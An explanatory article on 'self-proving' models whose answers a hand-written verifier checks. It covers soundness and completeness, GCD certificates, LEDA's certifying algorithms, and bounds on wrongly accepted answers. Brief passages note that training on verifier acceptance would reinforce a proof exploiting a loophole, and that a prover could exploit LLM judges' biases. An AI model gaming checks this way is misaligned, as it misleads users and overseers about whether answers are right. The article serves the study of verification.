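# Per-input correctness guarantees for models that prove their own answers

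## Why does a high accuracy score not settle whether one answer is right?

A self-proving model is a machine-learning model that follows each answer with a proof, which a fixed checking algorithm then accepts or rejects. The algorithm is designed so that, on every input, it has only a small, stated chance of accepting a wrong answer, no matter who or what produced the proof. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) named these models in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, which opens with a student, Bob, who gets stuck on a question while preparing for an algebra exam. He asks a large language model, which answers 42. Bob has read that this model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, and he has to decide whether to believe its answer to his question.

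Asking the model to explain itself may not help much. A language model can give a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer, and it can also reach the right answer but fail to argue for it convincingly.

### What the 90% describes

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs on the examples come close to the desired ones. Nobody writes down the steps that lead from an algebra question to its answer. The output can also vary between runs, so Bob might ask the same question twice and get two different answers.

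An output is right or wrong relative to a ground truth, which is the function or relation that specifies the correct outputs for each input. It is a function if every input has exactly one correct output, and a relation if an input may have several or none. Bob's question has a ground truth even if nobody has ever worked out the answer.

The input distribution is the probability distribution that inputs are assumed to come from, or roughly, which questions the model gets and how often. Accuracy, which some papers call "correctness", is the probability that the model's output is correct on an input drawn from that distribution. A benchmark estimates accuracy by asking the model a sample of questions with known answers and calculating the fraction it gets right.

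The 90% describes the model's performance on a whole population of questions. Suppose the benchmark has 1,000 questions and the model gets 900 right. The 100 failures could be scattered at random, or they could be nearly all the questions of one type, such as those with nested absolute values. The score is 90% either way. If Bob's question is of a type the model nearly always fails, the answer is almost certainly wrong, but he can't tell that from the score. His question may not be typical anyway, since he asked it because he was stuck. Even if it were typical, 90% would only be a reasonable estimate of the chance that the answer is right. About one answer in ten would still be wrong, and Bob couldn't tell from the score whether his was one of them.

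A larger benchmark gives a more precise estimate of average accuracy, but even a perfect score on a million questions would show only that failures are rare on questions of that kind. Bob's question could still be one of the failures. An average-case guarantee concerns the share of inputs on which something holds, weighted by the input distribution, whereas a worst-case guarantee holds for every input, including one an adversary chose because the model fails on it. Bob needs a guarantee of the second kind because he has one question and one answer.

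### Checking a factorisation

In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne published a list of numbers that he took to be prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and themselves. One of them was 2^67 − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented two factors of it, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. In the popular version of the story, Cole silently did the multiplication on a blackboard, and later said that finding the factors had taken "three years of Sundays". Corry warns in *Hunting Prime Numbers* that both details rest only on the mathematician E. T. Bell, whose historical accounts are unreliable. But anyone can multiply the two factors by hand and see that Mersenne was wrong, without relying on Bell's account.

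Cole is the prover, the party that tries to convince somebody that an output is correct. The output is "this number is not prime". Anyone who multiplies the two factors and compares the result with the number plays the verifier, the efficient algorithm that accepts or rejects the output. The two factors are the certificate, a proof that the prover sends in a single message and that the verifier checks without asking questions. A certificate is the simplest case, and in other proof systems the verifier questions the prover over several rounds. The multiplication shows only that the large number is not prime. A complete factorisation would also require checking that the two factors are prime.

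Finding a number's factors can take far more computation than checking them. In September 2026 Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, a 260-digit number from an old cryptographic challenge. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* puts the computation at about 4,900 days on a single graphics processor, worth roughly $414,000. Dividing RSA-260 by the 130-digit factor that Lu published confirms the result, as Scientific American explained. The same month Stephen Weis, of Anthropic, factored the slightly longer RSA-896 with help from the company's AI model Claude. That took about 30 processor-years, according to Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?*, which is more than twice as long as RSA-260 took. The comparison is rough because the two projects ran on different machines, but the extra ten digits or so make almost no difference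 to the check.

Checking a factorization takes less work than finding one because the verifier is given the factors and only has to multiply them. That could change, since no fast method for factoring large numbers is publicly known, but nobody has proved that none exists. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) reports rumours that OpenAI or Anthropic has found one, though neither has published such a method. If a fast method did appear, multiplying the factors would still be a valid check, but it would save less work.

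The certificate makes it possible to check an answer faster than one could find it. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives a short argument for this. Suppose a program could quickly tell whether a bare "yes" or "no" is the correct answer to any given yes-or-no question. One could then run it on both answers and keep the one it accepts, which would solve the original problem just as quickly. Checking a bare answer to such a question is therefore about as hard as finding it, so a checker that is faster than every solver needs extra information. Amit and colleagues require the verifier to be more efficient than an honest prover. Without that requirement, the verifier could do the whole computation itself, and the proof would be pointless.

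The check also works without any trust in the solver. The product of two numbers is the same whether they came from Cole, a computer or a lucky guess. Even a cheat who knows how the check works can't pass off false factors, because they won't multiply to the right number. More generally, Amit and colleagues require their verifier to withstand provers that have its specification and unlimited computing power. A rejection is less informative than an acceptance, because a correct answer can come with a flawed proof.

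### Certifying algorithms

Computer scientists applied this idea to ordinary software long before anyone applied it to learned models. McConnell and colleagues call an algorithm certifying if it produces, with each output, an easily checked certificate, or "witness", that the output is correct. They trace the idea to al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra, which describes a partial check for multiplications, and to an extended form of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

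The extended version of Euclid's algorithm returns the greatest common divisor along with two multipliers. For 84 and 30, the divisor is 6 and the multipliers are −1 and 3, which give 3 × 30 − 84 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. Since 6 divides both, it is the greatest common divisor. The user can check this without knowing how the algorithm works.

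Their main teaching example comes from graph theory. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some pairs of which are joined by edges. It is bipartite if one can colour every vertex red or green so that each edge joins a red vertex to a green one. A conventional program that tests whether a graph is bipartite prints "yes" or "no". A certifying program supplies the colouring with a "yes", and the user checks that the two ends of each edge have different colours. With a "no" it supplies an odd cycle, a closed loop with an odd number of edges, such as a triangle. An odd cycle cannot be coloured this way because the colours would have to alternate around the loop, and the starting vertex would end up needing both.

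The standard program needs very little change to produce these certificates. It already colours vertices outwards from a starting vertex, and it now also records the vertex from which it reached each new one. If an edge joins two vertices of the same colour, the program follows the records back from both ends until the two paths meet. The paths and the edge together form an odd cycle.

Every graph that is not bipartite contains an odd cycle. This theorem explains why the program can always find a certificate, but the user does not need to know it. The user only has to understand why an odd cycle rules out a two-colouring, which is much easier. McConnell and colleagues find that in most of their examples, too, the hard mathematics lies in showing that a certificate always exists, and the person checking one can ignore it.

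### Why LEDA adopted them

A bug turned certifying algorithms into an engineering practice. In 1989, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher began building LEDA, a library of efficient data structures and algorithms. A program added in 1991 tested whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without any edges crossing. The program implemented a well-known algorithm by Hopcroft and Tarjan, and its developers had tested it on a small number of graphs. In 1993, a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher a graph that the program had classified as non-planar, along with a drawing of it with no crossing edges. They took some days to find the mistake.

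Hopcroft and Tarjan's algorithm was correct, but the error was in the code. Users had believed the program partly because they knew the algorithm was sound. Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that a yes or no alone was not enough for such a complicated question, and that a program should justify its answers in a way users can easily check.

For a planar graph, LEDA's revised test returns a planar embedding, which lists the edges around each vertex in the order they would appear in a drawing. The checker traces the regions this order implies and counts them. If the graph is connected, Euler's formula requires the number of vertices plus the number of regions to equal the number of edges plus two. For a non-planar graph, the test returns a Kuratowski subgraph, which is a copy of one of two small patterns that cannot be drawn without edges crossing. One pattern has five points, each joined to all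 the others. The other has two groups of three points, with every point in one group joined to every point in the other. The copy may have extra vertices along its edges. LEDA's *Planarity Testing*, a page of the library's guide, documents a separate function that checks whether a list of edges forms such a subgraph.

Producing the certificates was slow at first. Mehlhorn and Näher found the known fast methods for extracting a Kuratowski subgraph too complicated to implement. Their first version deleted edges one at a time and reran the test after each deletion, so its running time grew with the square of the graph's size, while the old test's grew linearly. They later developed a fast method.

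According to *Certifying Algorithms* (Mehlhorn, 2014), a talk with the same title as the survey, the pair claimed to be the first to make the idea the design principle of a large library, in 1995. The appeal was partly practical. Ordinary testing works only on inputs whose correct output is already known, whereas a certifying program is tested each time it runs. Errors also show up in the component that made them, before they spread to others. And a user who understands only the checker can accept results from a remote server or from a program whose code is secret.

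Checkers tend to be short. In the LEDA library, the planarity module has 900 lines of code and its checkers have 130. The module for maximum matching, which pairs up as many vertices as possible along edges, has 280 lines and its checker has 26. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, 2019) reports that by 2010 several years of intensive use had revealed no error in any of the library's graph algorithms. It adds that an error could have gone unnoticed if a checker had missed it.

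Researchers trying to prove the matching checker correct found a flaw in it. It never tested whether the edges in the proposed matching belonged to the graph, because its programmers had assumed they did. Researchers still formally verified versions of several checkers between 2011 and 2014, while a brief attempt to verify the matching program itself ended with an estimate that the work would take several person-years.

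*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) applies the same approach to a system that checks the answers of logic solvers. AI agents wrote all of the system's code and proofs, and a human reviewed only the specifications. If a solver reports that a set of conditions can be met, it can supply values that meet them, and anyone can test those values. If it reports that the conditions cannot be met, it has no values to supply, so the system counts the answer only when a formally verified checker accepts a certificate for it. This caution seems justified, because Philipp found wrong "cannot be met" answers from the widely used solvers z3 and clasp.

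### When the solver is learned

Mehlhorn and Näher could repair their planarity test because they had a correct algorithm to compare the code with, whereas a learned model has no such algorithm. Nobody can prove in advance that Bob's model answers every algebra question correctly, and a score of 90% would mean that it doesn't. Further training might correct one wrong answer but make some right answers wrong.

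A learned model's certificates are also less dependable than those of a correctly written certifying program, which finds a valid certificate for every legitimate input. The model learns to write proofs through training, much as it learns to give answers, and it can fail at either.

Amit and colleagues therefore attach the worst-case guarantee to the verifier alone. People write the verifier by hand for one particular ground truth and prove mathematically that it rejects wrong outputs with high probability on every input. The model has only an average-case measure, the share of inputs on which it produces an answer that the verifier accepts. If such a verifier exists for Bob's kind of question, he can use it to check the 42 without relying on the 90%. If the verifier rejects the answer, he can ask the model again or look for a better model.

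## What exactly does the guarantee say?

*A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, which Amit and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, gives formulas for the verifier's worst-case guarantee and the model's average-case guarantee. They first posted these definitions in May 2024 under a different title.

In their example, prover Paul claims that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, and verifier Veronica wants to know whether he is right. Paul sends her two more integers, 1 and −1. Veronica calculates 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53, then checks that 53 divides both 212 (four times) and 159 (three times). Mathematicians call 1 and −1 Bézout coefficients, and the extended version of Euclid's algorithm returns them.

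### Accuracy, written as a formula

In the definitions, inputs and outputs are finite strings of tokens, the small units of text that a language model reads and writes. Five symbols are enough to define accuracy:

- x is an input, here the pair (212, 159).
- y is an output, here 53.
- F is the ground truth, so F(x) is the correct output for x. For now, every input has exactly one.
- μ is the input distribution, and x ∼ μ means that x is a random draw from it.
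- M is the model, and y ∼ M(x) means that y is one random output of the model on x.

A model is α-correct, for a number α between 0 and 1, if

Pr[y = F(x)] ≥ α, where x ∼ μ and y ∼ M(x).

The probability is taken over both the choice of input and the model's own randomness. Bob's 90% is an estimate of this probability for algebra questions. The probability depends on μ, so a model could be 0.99-correct on pairs of numbers below 10,000 and nearly useless on pairs of hundred-digit numbers.

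### Completeness and soundness

The verifier V is an algorithm that receives x and y and then sends a prover P one query in each of R rounds. P answers each query, and after the last round V accepts or rejects. V may make random choices, and it must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. It receives P's answers but not the computation that produced them. A certificate like Paul's needs only one round, and the query can be blank.

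Let acc(P, x, y) be the probability that V accepts y as the output for x after querying P. V is a verifier for F with soundness error s if it has two properties.

**Completeness:** there is an honest prover H such that, for every input x, acc(H, x, F(x)) = 1.

**Soundness:** for every prover P, every input x and every output y ≠ F(x), acc(P, x, y) ≤ s.

Completeness requires at least one prover that succeeds on every input. Soundness applies to all provers, all inputs and all wrong outputs. Neither property depends on the distribution μ, so the only randomness in soundness comes from the verifier and the prover during their exchange.

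This makes s a much stronger guarantee than an average error rate. If s is 1/1,000, the verifier has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting any given wrong output, even one chosen to fool it. By contrast, a checker that misses one wrong output in 1,000 on average might accept a particular wrong output every time, and anyone who discovered that output could use it repeatedly.

Neither property is worth much alone. An algorithm that rejects everything is perfectly sound, and one that accepts everything is complete.

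Computer scientists had used these two properties for decades before anyone applied them to learned models. *Probabilistic Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2008) gives the standard version, which concerns true and false statements; for a model's answer, the statement is "y is the correct output for x". The standard version allows a soundness error of 1/2, because running the protocol several times lowers it. Some definitions also let the honest prover fail occasionally. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) allows both kinds of error, but in its benchmark protocols an honest prover fails with probability at most 10^−10, and a false claim passes with probability at most 2^−23, or about one in 8.4 million.

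### Why a wrong divisor has no certificate

Veronica's check has a soundness error of zero, and the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose the input is a pair of positive integers a and b, the claimed answer is y, and the certificate is a pair of integers z₀ and z₁. Veronica accepts if all of the following hold:

- y is positive.
- z₀a + z₁b = y.
- y divides both a and b.

Let g be the true greatest common divisor of a and b. If y divides both a and b, it is a common divisor, so it can't be larger than g. Since g divides a and b, it also divides z₀a + z₁b, which is y. Because y is positive, it must be at least as large as g, so y = g.

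A wrong positive answer therefore has no valid certificate. Veronica makes no random choices, so acc(P, x, y) is exactly 0 for every prover and every wrong y, and s = 0.

The tests catch different mistakes. If Paul claims 1, which divides both numbers but isn't their greatest common divisor, no multipliers will give his answer, because every sum 212z₀ + 159z₁ is a multiple of 53. If he claims 106, the multipliers 2 and −2 give his answer, since 424 − 318 = 106, but 106 doesn't divide 159. If he claims 51, the wrong answer Amit and colleagues use, he fails both tests.

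Completeness holds because the extended Euclidean algorithm finds multipliers for every pair. For 212 and 159, dividing 212 by 159 leaves 53 = 212 − 159. Dividing 159 by 53 leaves no remainder, so the algorithm returns 53 with the multipliers 1 and −1. The pairs (4, −5) and (−2, 3) are also valid certificates, because 848 − 795 = 53 and −424 + 477 = 53. A model can therefore pass without reproducing the honest prover's certificate.

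The requirement that y be positive is easy to overlook, but without it Veronica would accept −53 if Paul claimed it as the answer and sent −1 and 1. The equation would hold because −212 + 159 = −53, and the divisibility test would pass because 212 = (−4) × (−53) and 159 = (−3) × (−53).

The check in Amit and colleagues' appendix has this gap, because it tests the equation and divisibility but not the sign. McConnell and colleagues avoid the problem in their version of the proof by assuming that the claimed divisor is not negative.

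Soundness covers every possible output, including unlikely ones. A model that learned from positive answers would probably never write −53, but it could, because the number format in the experiments of Amit and colleagues includes a sign. Without the sign test, Veronica would accept −53 with certainty, so the soundness error would be 1, the worst possible value. Requiring y > 0 brings it back to 0. This test also rules out the answer 0 with the multipliers 0 and 0, which satisfies the equation and would cause a division by zero in a carelessly written program.

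### Why soundness covers every prover

Goldreich points out that a verifier who trusted the prover wouldn't need a proof. A more specific reason to distrust learned models is that training rewards acceptance. Amit and colleagues propose a training method called reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, in which the model produces an output and answers the verifier's queries. The training algorithm changes the parameters only when the verifier accepts, to make the accepted transcript more likely. It never compares the output with the ground truth. If the verifier had a loophole, training would reinforce a transcript that exploited it as much as an honest one.

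A soundness proof must also allow for a prover that knows how the check works, because the training algorithm has the verifier's code and runs it constantly. A proof that relied on keeping the code secret would fail before anyone used the model.

The guarantee holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power, so nobody has to estimate how capable the model is or its successor will be. For example, a wrong positive divisor has no Bézout coefficients, so no amount of computation will find them.

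Goldreich shows that each verifier has a best possible opponent, a prover that at every point in the exchange sends the message giving it the highest chance of eventual acceptance. If this prover can't get a wrong output accepted with probability above s, no other prover can, so it is enough to analyze this one to prove the bound for all provers.

The prover must not know the verifier's random choices in advance. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes an organiser checking a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. The schedule must meet J requirements about speakers and rooms, and the organiser picks one at random and checks it against fixed records. If the schedule breaks at least one requirement, this check exposes it with probability at least 1/J. With 20 requirements, a bad schedule passes at most 95% of the time. This guarantee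 is weak, but it holds for every bad schedule, whatever wrote it. If the prover knew which requirement the organiser would pick, it could satisfy that one, break others, and pass every time.

Veronica has no such secret, since her check involves no random choices. Goldreich proves that any kind of statement with an interactive proof whose soundness error is zero also has a certificate that a verifier can check without randomness. Asking questions can therefore extend the range of provable statements only if the verifier accepts some risk of error.

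Some proof systems give a weaker guarantee. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) distinguish statistical soundness, which holds against provers with unlimited computing power, from computational soundness, which holds only against provers that run in polynomial time. Systems with only computational soundness are called arguments, and they can be more efficient. Chen and colleagues study computations that consult an outside source, such as a human judge or a database. One of their arguments needs a constant number of rounds, whereas their proof systems with statistical soundness need more rounds as the computation gets deeper. Unlike the work of Amit and colleagues, this argument relies on an assumption about what the prover can't compute.

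A second language model can't replace the verifier unless someone can bound its chance of passing a false claim for every prover. High agreement with people doesn't provide that bound. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers judge model-based checkers by their average performance, which can hide systematic failures. Language models that grade answers agree well with people overall, yet they tend to favour answers in certain positions, longer answers and answers they wrote themselves. A prover could exploit any of these biases.

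### Why the verifier must be cheaper than the honest prover

Euclid's algorithm runs in polynomial time, so Veronica could meet every condition so far, with s = 0, by ignoring Paul's certificate and computing the divisor herself. The requirement that the verifier be more efficient than the honest prover rules this out.

Amit and colleagues measure running time because that is the usual choice, and mention memory and circuit depth (the number of steps that must happen one after another) as alternatives. They compare the verifier only with the honest prover. Chen and colleagues use a stricter version called a doubly-efficient proof, in which the honest prover must run in polynomial time and the verifier in close to linear time, while a dishonest prover may have unlimited computing power.

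For greatest common divisors, checking a proof can save a modest amount of work over computing the answer. Veronica's check takes two multiplications, an addition and two divisions with remainder, however large the numbers are. This saves nothing on 212 and 159, because Euclid's algorithm also needs only two divisions. But Euclid's algorithm needs 18 divisions on 6,765 and 4,181, which are neighbouring Fibonacci numbers.

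GMP's *Extended GCD*, a page in the manual of a widely used arithmetic library, gives the time for finding the divisor and its multipliers as O(M(N) log N) for very large numbers. Here M(N) is the time for multiplying two numbers of length N (this M is not the model), and the O means "up to a constant factor". The check takes a constant number of multiplications and divisions, so it is faster by roughly a factor of log N, which is a far smaller saving than in factorisation. The greatest common divisor is useful mainly as an example in which every part of the definition is easy to see.

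### Verifiability

Completeness and soundness describe the verifier. They would hold even if no learned model existed. To describe the model, Amit and colleagues introduce verifiability, which is

Pr[V accepts y after questioning M], where x ∼ μ and y ∼ M(x).

The model first generates the output y, then acts as the prover and answers the verifier's queries about y. A model is β-self-proving with respect to V and μ if its verifiability is at least β.

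If a tester draws 1,000 pairs of numbers from μ and Veronica accepts the model's answer and certificate on 900 of them, the estimated verifiability is 0.9. The 100 rejections may include both wrong divisors and right divisors with bad certificates, which verifiability doesn't distinguish.

The formula depends on the ground truth F only through V, which somebody has already proved to be a verifier for F. The tester can therefore estimate verifiability on new inputs without knowing the correct answers, but would need them to estimate accuracy.

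The table shows what each property describes and where it applies.

| Property | Describes | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | the verifier | every input, with one honest prover |
| Soundness, with error s | the verifier | every input, every wrong output and every prover |
| Accuracy, at least α | the model | the average over μ |
| Verifiability, at least β | the model, for a given verifier | the average over μ |

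If a user replaces the model, or starts asking a different mix of questions, α and β can change but s stays the same.

The honest prover succeeds on every input, but the model is held to a lower standard. Completeness only guarantees that a successful prover exists, and Amit and colleagues don't expect training to reproduce it perfectly.

A model can also fail when its output is close to the honest prover's. If it sends (1, −2) instead of (1, −1), only one number is off by one, but Veronica computes 212 − 318 = −106 and rejects.

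Longer exchanges create more chances for this kind of failure. Zhang and colleagues, who study human verifiers, note that each extra check protects against false claims but also gives a true claim another chance to fail. If a model answered each query adequately with probability 0.99, independently, it would get through 50 rounds only about 60% of the time.

The benchmark by Shu and colleagues shows that a model can often fail even when a successful prover exists. Each of its 100 cases has a reference program that gets the verifier to accept. With limited time and tools, and without seeing that program, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol passed an average of 62 cases over three runs. In 8 of the 40 cases with several rounds, it found the right method but still failed.

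Chen and colleagues describe self-proving models as having standard soundness and "relaxed distributional completeness". The definition requires success on a large share of inputs rather than on every input, and keeps the standard protection against wrong outputs.

### From verifiability to accuracy

A high verifiability implies a high accuracy, as long as s is small. Whenever V accepts, the output is either correct or wrong, so

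Pr[accept] = Pr[accept and correct] + Pr[accept and wrong].

The probability that an output is both accepted and correct can't exceed the probability that it is correct. For the wrong outputs, soundness applies with the model itself as the prover. V accepts each wrong output with probability at most s, so the average over all inputs and outputs can't exceed s either. This gives

Pr[accept] ≤ Pr[correct] + s.

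If the model is β-self-proving, the left side is at least β, so the accuracy is at least β − s. The model is therefore (β − s)-correct.

For the greatest common divisor, the soundness error s is 0, so the accuracy is at least as high as the verifiability. A model that convinces the verifier on 96% of inputs must be correct on at least 96% of inputs. *Self-Proving Models*, a lecture at MIT (Paradise, 2026), sets the same guarantee as an exercise in terms of failure rates. If the model fails to convince the verifier on at most a fraction ε of inputs, and the soundness error is δ, then its accuracy is at least 1 − δ − ε.

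The bound is loose when s is large, because it counts the full s even though only wrong outputs can cause a false acceptance. If the accuracy is α, a fraction 1 − α of outputs are wrong, so Pr[accept] is at most α + s(1 − α). Solving for α gives a sharper bound, an accuracy of at least (β − s)/(1 − s). With β = 0.9 and s = 0.5, this guarantees an accuracy of 0.8, compared with 0.4 from the simple bound. The two bounds are nearly the same when s is close to zero.

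High accuracy does not imply high verifiability. A model could output the right divisor for almost every pair and still have a verifiability of zero because it never learned to produce the multipliers.

### Approximate answers

The definitions above treat every output as either correct or wrong, but in many tasks a near miss is good enough. Amit and colleagues use the example of counting the primes up to some number x below one billion. If x is 100, the correct answer is 25. A user who needs only a rough figure might be happy with 26, but under these definitions 26 is as wrong as 1,000.

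The general version measures how wrong an output is with a loss function ℓ(x, y), which gives a number from 0 (correct) to 1. For prime counting, the loss could be the distance between y and the true count, divided by one billion, with a loss of 1 for any answer above one billion. The user also chooses a threshold λ, the largest loss that is still acceptable. To allow an error of up to 2, λ would be two billionths. A model is (α, λ)-correct if

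Pr[ℓ(x, y) ≤ λ] ≥ α, where x ∼ μ and y ∼ M(x).

The verifier's two properties change accordingly:

- **Completeness:** there is an honest prover H such that acc(H, x, y) = 1 whenever ℓ(x, y) = 0.
- **Soundness:** for every prover P, acc(P, x, y) ≤ s whenever ℓ(x, y) > λ.

This leaves a gap between the two. In the example, an honest prover can always get 25 accepted, and no prover can get 28 accepted with probability above s. The verifier may accept or reject 26 and 27. When it accepts an answer, the user has evidence that the answer is within 2 of the truth, but not that it is exact.

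The definition of verifiability and the derivation stay the same, with "acceptable" in place of "correct". A β-self-proving model has probability at least β − s of producing an output whose loss is at most λ.

If the loss is the fraction of tokens in y that would have to change to make it correct, the result is close to an older idea called an interactive proof of proximity. With λ = 0.01 and an output of 10,000 tokens, soundness applies only if more than 100 tokens would have to change, so an output with 100 wrong tokens might pass.

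The older systems allow this looseness for speed. Chen and colleagues use them in settings where it is impractical for the verifier to read all the data. A small sample is more likely to reveal an error in a string that is wrong in many places than in one with a single error. In the construction they rely on, the number of positions the verifier reads depends on the distance it has to detect and on the soundness error, not on the length of the string. Amit and colleagues instead allow the looseness because people who use machine learning are often satisfied with outputs that are nearly right.

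### Tasks with several correct answers, or none

Many tasks have more than one correct output. If the task is to find a factor of 15 other than 1 and 15, both 3 and 5 are correct. A bipartite graph always has at least two valid colourings, since swapping red and green in one gives another. The ground truth is then a relation, a set of pairs (x, y) in which y is a correct output for x. The loss function already covers this because it is 0 for every pair in the relation and above 0 for every other pair.

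Completeness now applies to every correct output. The honest prover must be able to prove 5 correct as well as 3, even if it would have chosen 3 itself, so a model that outputs 5 can still have a proof available.

Whether Veronica needs her sign test also depends on the choice of relation. In abstract algebra, mathematicians often define the greatest common divisor only up to sign, so 53 and −53 are equally good answers for 212 and 159. If the ground-truth relation contains both, her check is sound without the sign test. She needs the test only if the answer must be positive.

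Some inputs may have no correct output. If the task is to find a factor and the input is prime, the verifier must reject every proposed factor, except with probability s. This limits the verifiability a model can reach. If 20% of the inputs are prime and s = 0, even a perfect model can reach at most 0.8. The task's designer could raise this maximum by making "prime" a correct output for those inputs, but the verifier would then need to check proofs that a number is prime.

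## What may a user conclude when the verifier accepts?

Suppose a verifier with a soundness error of s = 0.01 accepts Bob's 42. Soundness limits Pr[accept | wrong], the probability that the verifier accepts if the output is wrong, to at most 1%. Bob wants to know Pr[wrong | accept], the probability that the output is wrong if the verifier accepts. To work that out, he also has to know something about the model, so he can't conclude from soundness alone that 42 has at most a 1% chance of being wrong.

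### How many accepted answers are wrong?

If a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 500 right, and proves 90% of its right answers, the verifier accepts 450 right answers. It accepts each wrong answer with probability at most 1%, so on average it accepts at most 5 of the 500 wrong answers. At most 5 of 455 accepted answers, or about 1.1%, are therefore wrong on average.

The general formula is Bayes' rule. If α is the accuracy and c is the probability that the verifier accepts a correct output, then

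Pr[wrong | accept] ≤ (1 − α)s / ((1 − α)s + αc).

The rule is simpler in terms of odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is right by at least c/s, which is 0.9/0.01 = 90 in the example, so odds of 1 to 1 become at least 90 to 1. If the model is right only 1% of the time, the odds start at 1 to 99 and may rise only to 90 to 99, so more than half of the accepted answers could be wrong.

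The table gives the largest possible share of accepted answers that are wrong, with c = 0.9 throughout. The last column uses the bound from the benchmark by Shu and colleagues.

| Accuracy | s = 0.01 | s = 2^−23 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.12% | 1 in 68 million |
| 50% | 1.1% | 1 in 7.5 million |
| 1% | 52% | 1 in 76,000 |
| 0.1% | 92% | 1 in 7,600 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same formula for a verifier that accepts every correct answer and shows that the share of accepted answers that are wrong always rises as the model gets weaker.

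Bob probably knows neither α nor c, but he can get a rougher bound from the verifiability β, which a tester can estimate without knowing any correct answers. At most a fraction s of all outputs are both wrong and accepted, and a fraction β are accepted, so Pr[wrong | accept] is at most s/β. In the example β is 0.455, which gives a bound of 2.2%. This is twice the earlier figure because it allows for every output being wrong.

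A low rate of false acceptance is of little use if the checker also rejects nearly all the right answers. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, tested this on 414 hard questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A small Llama model answered correctly on about 12% of attempts, and a learned scoring model decided which answers to accept, with a threshold that let through 5% of the wrong ones. With an average of two attempts per question, the system accepted a right answer on 1.0% of the questions and a wrong one on 7.8%, so nearly nine in ten accepted answers were wrong. The scoring model also accepted only about 5% of the right answers, so c/s, the ratio of the two acceptance rates, was about 1, and acceptance barely changed the odds that an answer was right.

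When correct outputs are rare, a user may have to read many accepted ones to find a correct one. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, calculate how many reviews experts need to find a valid AI-written solution to a research problem. If 1% of the solutions are valid, and a checker passes 95% of the valid ones and 10% of the invalid ones, their formula gives about 11 reviews for each valid solution.

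### What holds for a single input

The percentages in the table are averages over the input distribution. Bob's question could be one that the model always gets wrong, in which case every acceptance on it would be false, however small s is. A tiny s would only make such an acceptance very unlikely.

If Bob uses an answer only when the verifier accepts it, the probability that he will use a wrong answer is at most s for every question, even the model's worst. This bound applies to the whole procedure, before he asks the question. Once the verifier has accepted, either the answer is right or something happened that had a probability of at most s. How seriously he should take the second possibility depends on how likely he thought the model was to get this question right.

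If the verifier's soundness error s is 0, it never accepts a wrong output, so both conditional probabilities are zero and the user can ignore the model's accuracy. When the verifier accepts 53 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, that answer is correct, even if the model has been wrong on every other pair.

### Running the verifier again on the same output

A verifier with soundness error s = 0.01 can reduce that error to 0.01^5, or 10^−10, by questioning the prover five times about the same output and accepting only if all five runs succeed. If the output is wrong, the first run succeeds with probability at most 0.01. Each later run uses new random choices, so it also succeeds with probability at most 0.01, whatever happened in the earlier runs.

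Shu and colleagues use repetition to test whether two graphs are different or only have differently labelled vertices. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the graphs are the same apart from their labels, the prover can only guess, and it is right with probability 1/2. The verifier asks 24 such questions and accepts only if every answer is correct, which reduces the chance of wrongly accepting to 2^−24, or about 1 in 17 million.

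Extra runs, like extra rounds, give a learned model more chances to fail on a right answer, so some protocols don't require every run to succeed. In one test, even the honest prover can fail a single challenge, so the verifier issues 128 challenges and accepts if at least 64 succeed. The chances of rejecting an honest prover and of accepting a dishonest one are both still tiny, because a dishonest prover passes each challenge much less often than an honest one.

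The verifier must make new random choices in every run. If it picked the same graph and the same shuffle each time, a prover that guessed correctly once could repeat its answer. As with the conference schedule, the prover also must not know the choices in advance, or it could answer all 24 questions correctly. In the benchmark, the verifier generates its choices from a random seed that the prover never receives.

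Repeating a check without this kind of randomness may achieve very little. A wrong program that passes a fixed set of tests will normally pass them again. Asking several language models to judge an answer isn't independent repetition either. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems from MATH-500 were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges. The judges accepted a wrong answer about half the time on average, so if their mistakes had been independent, only about 15% of the wrong answers would have been accepted by six or more.

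Taking the majority of nine judgments instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA the same change cut it by a quarter, so extra judgments help only sometimes. Nie and colleagues also found that repeated judgments by one model caught more invalid solutions at first, but the improvement then levelled off. Soundness avoids this problem because it limits the chance of acceptance for each wrong output, including the most convincing one.

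### Trying until the verifier accepts

Retrying has the opposite effect, because now a single success is enough. Suppose Bob asks the model again whenever the verifier rejects, and the model is wrong every time. The chance that the verifier accepts at least one of k wrong outputs can be as high as

1 − (1 − s)^k.

With s = 0.01, this is about 5% after five tries and 63% after 100. With s = 2^−23, it is about 0.001% after 100 tries and 11% after a million.

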